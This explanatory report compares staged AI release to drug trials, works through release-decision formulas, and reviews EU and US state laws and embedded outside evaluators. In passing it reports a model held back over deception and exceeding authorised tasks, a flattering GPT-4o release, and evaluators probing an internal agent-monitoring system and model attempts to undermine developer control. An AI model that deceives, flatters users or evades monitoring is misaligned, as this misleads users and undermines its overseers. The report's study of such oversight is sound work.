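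Drug companies have released products in stages for decades. After laboratory and animal tests, researchers give a drug to roughly 20 to 100 people in a phase 1 trial to look for side effects and find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 usually involves 300 to 3,000. Regulators keep collecting reports of harm after approval, because even a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000.

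AI developers could copy several parts of this system, including its progressively larger stages, comparison groups and continued monitoring. But the comparison fails in some important ways.

Weidinger and colleagues point out that it is hard to define what a test of a general-purpose model should measure, because the model has no single use. A trial of a blood pressure drug can measure blood pressure. For a general-purpose model, a safe result on homework help is little evidence of how it will advise someone who has stopped taking her medication. The same request can also produce different answers, and a person's relationship with a chatbot can develop in unexpected ways over months.

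A drug also stays the same after its trial, and a manufacturer that changes the formula may have to test it again, but developers often change a chatbot's model, instructions or memory within weeks. Repeating every stage for each update would be impractical, so somebody has to judge which changes are big enough to need new trials. The GPT-4o episode shows that an update that seems minor can matter a great deal.

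Most drugs mainly affect the person who takes them, so a trial can randomise individual patients. Vaccines and antibiotics are exceptions, because vaccinating one person can protect her neighbours and overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. These two kinds of drug are the better model for AI products whose effects spread beyond their users.

### The risk to the first users

One objection to staged release is that it is already deployment. The first users are members of the public having real conversations, and some may be hurt by a failure that the developer was hoping to find. For a product with 1.2 billion weekly users, even a first stage of 1% is 12 million people. Unlike patients in a drug trial, they may not know that they are part of a test.

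Much of this is correct, so a developer shouldn't use the public to find faults that a cheaper test would have caught. But if the model will be released anyway, the alternative to a first stage is to expose everyone at once. Suppose a fault harms one user in 1,000. If the developer finds it during a first stage with 10,000 users, it has harmed about ten people, compared with about 1.2 million after a full release to 1.2 billion. Those ten people can still fairly complain if nobody asked whether they wanted to take part.

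To answer that complaint, the developer can tell people they have an early version, let them go back to the old one without losing anything, and give them a quick way to report harm and get help. It can also choose early users at random instead of starting in the country with the weakest regulator. Random selection conflicts with asking for volunteers, since people who agree to take part differ from those who don't. One way around this is to ask a random sample of users for permission, then use what the developer already knows about them to compare those who accept with those who refuse.

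The objection is decisive for failures that would be disastrous even once. The first 1,000 users of an agent that could disable a power grid might include the one who triggers the failure, so before the first stage, the developer has to limit what the agent can do.

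## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to release

Even excellent tests give a developer only estimates, and somebody still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. A simple rule compares the most harm that remains plausible after the tests with the most that the developer will accept:

release if U × N × s ≤ L

U is the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate, which here is the share of users who experience a failure. N is the number of people who will use the model, s is the average harm per failure, and L is the limit. A developer that chooses L after seeing the results will be tempted to choose a limit that the model meets.

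Suppose a new model answers questions about medicines, and none of 30,000 test users receives a dangerous dose. By the rule of three, the failure could still affect up to one user in 10,000. The developer expects 2 million users in the first month, so up to 200 of them could get a dangerous answer. Many will ask a pharmacist or ignore the advice, so the average harm across all 200 is five days of illness, or 1,000 days in total. The new model is better than the old one at spotting early signs of disease, which the developer expects to prevent 2,000 days of illness in the same month. If the developer's limit is that the harm must not exceed this benefit, it can release the model.

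The rule uses the upper limit because the best estimate after a clean test is zero, however small the test. If the rule used the best estimate, a developer could justify any release by testing almost nobody. After a clean test of only 3,000 users, the upper limit is still 10,000 days of illness, so the developer has to keep testing.

The developer should also set limits for separate groups, because all the harm that seemed tolerable across 2 million people could fall on one small group. If 1% of users speak Hausa, about 300 of the test users do too, and a clean result for 300 people is compatible with a failure rate of 1%. Among 20,000 Hausa-speaking users, that rate would mean 200 dangerous answers, the same number that seemed tolerable for all users.

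### Harm that nobody can undo

Now suppose that one dangerous answer in 100 causes permanent kidney damage, and that each case means ten years of poor health. The 200 dangerous answers would include two such cases, which add 7,300 days to the possible harm. The total of 8,300 days is above the limit of 2,000, so the developer should wait. The developer would need about 125,000 clean test users to get below the limit.

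A staged release could supply that evidence. A first stage of 100,000 people would produce at most about ten dangerous answers, with a 10% chance of one permanent injury. If careful follow-up found no dangerous answers, the total would reach 130,000 users without one, and the developer could continue the release. Whether a 10% chance of permanently damaging someone's kidneys is acceptable is a moral question that depends partly on whether the first users agreed to take part.

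This doesn't work if the first stage lets people download the model, because N then includes everyone who will ever use a copy.

### The cost of waiting

Another month of testing also has a cost, because users go without the new model's benefits. The extra month is worthwhile if

p × d × C > B

where p is the chance that a serious fault remains, d is the chance that the extra tests would find it, C is the harm it would do after release, and B is the benefit lost by waiting. In the example, B is 2,000 days of illness. If p is 5% and d is 80%, waiting makes sense only for a fault that would cost more than 50,000 days. A fault that makes 2,000 people ill for a week before the developer corrects it costs 14,000 days, so the developer should release the model and watch it closely. One that leaves 20 people in poor health for ten years costs 73,000 days, so the developer should wait.

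Waiting can also be risky, because the old model has faults too. If it gives a dangerous dose to one user in 5,000 each month, keeping it for another month would expose 400 of the 2 million users, twice the upper limit for the new model.

### What the figures take for granted

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks resemble the real ones, and that the testers have brought out everything the model can do. They thought many such assumptions could not yet be well justified.

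A single wrong assumption can reverse the decision. If the program that grades the medicine answers catches only a fifth of dangerous doses, the upper limit rises from one in 10,000 to one in 2,000. The possible harm is then 5,000 days of illness, and the developer should not release the model even if everybody recovers.

Testing for many failures at once weakens the limits too. Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With 20 independent kinds of failure, the chance that at least one limit is too low can reach 64%. To reduce that to about 5%, the developer can replace 3/n with 6/n, but getting the same limit then requires testing twice as many users.

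Slow harm may not produce separate failures that can be counted. Suppose a developer compares 5,000 users of a new model with 5,000 users of the old one and finds no difference in wellbeing, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. The result is still compatible with an average loss of up to about 0.4 points. One person would not notice a loss that small, but no formula can determine whether it is acceptable for a billion people.

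### The model that OpenAI held back

Test results sometimes stop a launch. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and staying within authorised tasks.

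This is good evidence that a developer with strong competitors will act on a bad result. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by holding back GPT-6.1, since it already offered GPT-6 Astra and had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by November. Deception and disobedience also show up within a single conversation or task, so we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would hold back a model because it might weaken people's friendships over a year.

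### What European law requires

None of the laws discussed here sets a maximum failure rate for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply.

The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the code's commitments. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to set criteria for acceptable systemic risk, judge the model against them, and use the result to decide whether to proceed. Before putting the model on the market, they must also send a report on the model and its risks to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The code therefore requires each developer to set something like the limit L, but lets it choose the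 value.

Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as follows:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories of the code must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the code, adds societal wellbeing to that list and gives harm to democratic processes as an example.

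Developers must therefore consider societal risks beyond the four and analyse any that they identify as systemic, but they have a lot of discretion over which risks they identify. The Act also ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so a developer could argue that a fault its model shares with much weaker models isn't a systemic risk.

### What three American states require

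California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

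- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the scale of the harm and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives, but the statute requires both.

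This definition leaves out slow or widely spread harm. If a model recommends wrong doses to thousands of people over a year and 100 of them die, the deaths don't come from a single incident, and giving bad medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update three of the law's definitions, such as that of a frontier model, but the definition of catastrophic risk isn't one of them.

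A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators when it releases a new frontier model. It must also publish and follow a framework that covers how it uses such assessments in deciding whether to release a model. The law doesn't set a level of risk that would rule out a release. An analysis for the California Legislature called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Developers must list the languages a model supports, but they don't have to show how safe it is in each one.

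New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's law (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section" (quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), so a developer could pass even if its model has a fault that the law doesn't cover.

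Both laws resemble California's. Governor Kathy Hochul presented the RAISE Act as building on California's framework, and the Illinois clause on outside assessment of "catastrophic risks" matches California's word for word. Slow and widely spread harm therefore probably falls outside these laws too.

### What experts believed in 2024

Well before Illinois passed its audit law, many experts wanted outsiders to examine models before release. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The ranges below show how agreement varied across the four risks.

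| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's own tests | 63–83% |
| Limits, set by a third party, that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

At least 97% of the experts thought each of these measures technically feasible. They also supported using them for bias and damage to democracy, which can build up slowly. They agreed less about fixed limits than about looking for problems, perhaps because it is hard to know in advance where to set the limits.

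The survey recorded opinions about measures that were mostly untried on a large scale. It also assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it, which probably raised the ratings. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what developers thought.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

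In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting outside evaluators work with roughly the same access as employees. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment. The first had already taken place in March 2026, when one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

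Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some dangers, because a company may use a model internally for months before the public sees it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures and controls, not just the model. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but METR's findings in March support it.

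Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results, though Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture's work covers red teaming, alignment and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.

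These remits mostly concern dangerous or disobedient models, not societal effects. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and alignment. Their non-exhaustive list of further uses includes security and regulatory compliance but not societal effects. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes a little further and asks evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm, though this still leaves out harm that nobody has recognised as an incident.

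An evaluator checking whether a developer follows the EU code could ask which societal risks it considered and how it tested them. But research on slow harm needs records of what users say over many months, and the open letter allows companies to withhold their customers' sensitive data. For now, a team within Anthropic studies how Claude affects people's thinking, work and relationships, as Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes. The team learns from interviews and from how people use Claude, which means much of its evidence comes after release.

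Who pays the evaluator is another difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The open letter says that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it evaluates. Accenture may struggle to meet that condition because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) raises questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

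Even an independent evaluator can achieve little if the developer ignores the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for the company's response, and want serious unresolved concerns to go to the board.

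### Who should answer for effects on society?

The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes a strong case for holding developers responsible. He worries about "algorithmic black swans", meaning societal disasters from AI that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He argues that the market won't prevent them, because developers are under pressure to outpace their rivals and don't pay for harm spread across society. A company that releases a model a month early gets an extra month's revenue, even if the model makes a million people's decisions slightly worse.

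Kolt wants regulators to anticipate such harm, use several easily expanded measures with different weaknesses, and keep trying new ones. He also wants them to give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. The upper limit U does this for failure rates. However, a regulator that gives unlimited weight to the worst imaginable outcome will never allow a release, so someone still has to decide how much extra weight to give.

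Kolt criticised the proposed AI Act for neglecting general-purpose models and systemic risk. The final Act covers both. His criticism fits California's law better, because a slow decline in a society's institutions would never meet that law's definition of a catastrophe.

Others doubt that a developer can be responsible for effects that depend on how people use its model. It can't know before release that a health ministry will replace its nurses with a chatbot, or that a council will keep judging public concern by the number of letters it receives. On this view, the organisations that use a model should test it in their own setting, and regulators should monitor what happens. If developers had to prove beforehand that a model wouldn't harm any institution, they would either release nothing or produce long reports full of guesses. Part of Kolt's argument supports this view, since he says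 these risks arise from complex social and technical systems, not from a single technology.

But monitoring finds harm only after people have suffered it, and some of them may never notice. An employer that buys a hiring tool can't retrain the model underneath or see which applicants its competitors reject. European rules for organisations that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring have also been delayed. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

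Responsibility should depend mainly on who can find and prevent the harm. A developer can test for flattery, wrong doses and poor performance in Hausa, and can correct them for everyone at once, so it should answer for these before release. Only a council can stop counting letters. A regulator has to bring the records together for errors that many hiring tools share.

Developers and outsiders have to share the work of finding harm that develops slowly. Before launch, the developer can publish which effects it considers plausible, how it will look for them and which results would make it withdraw the model. An outside evaluator can then compare users of the old and new models over a year.
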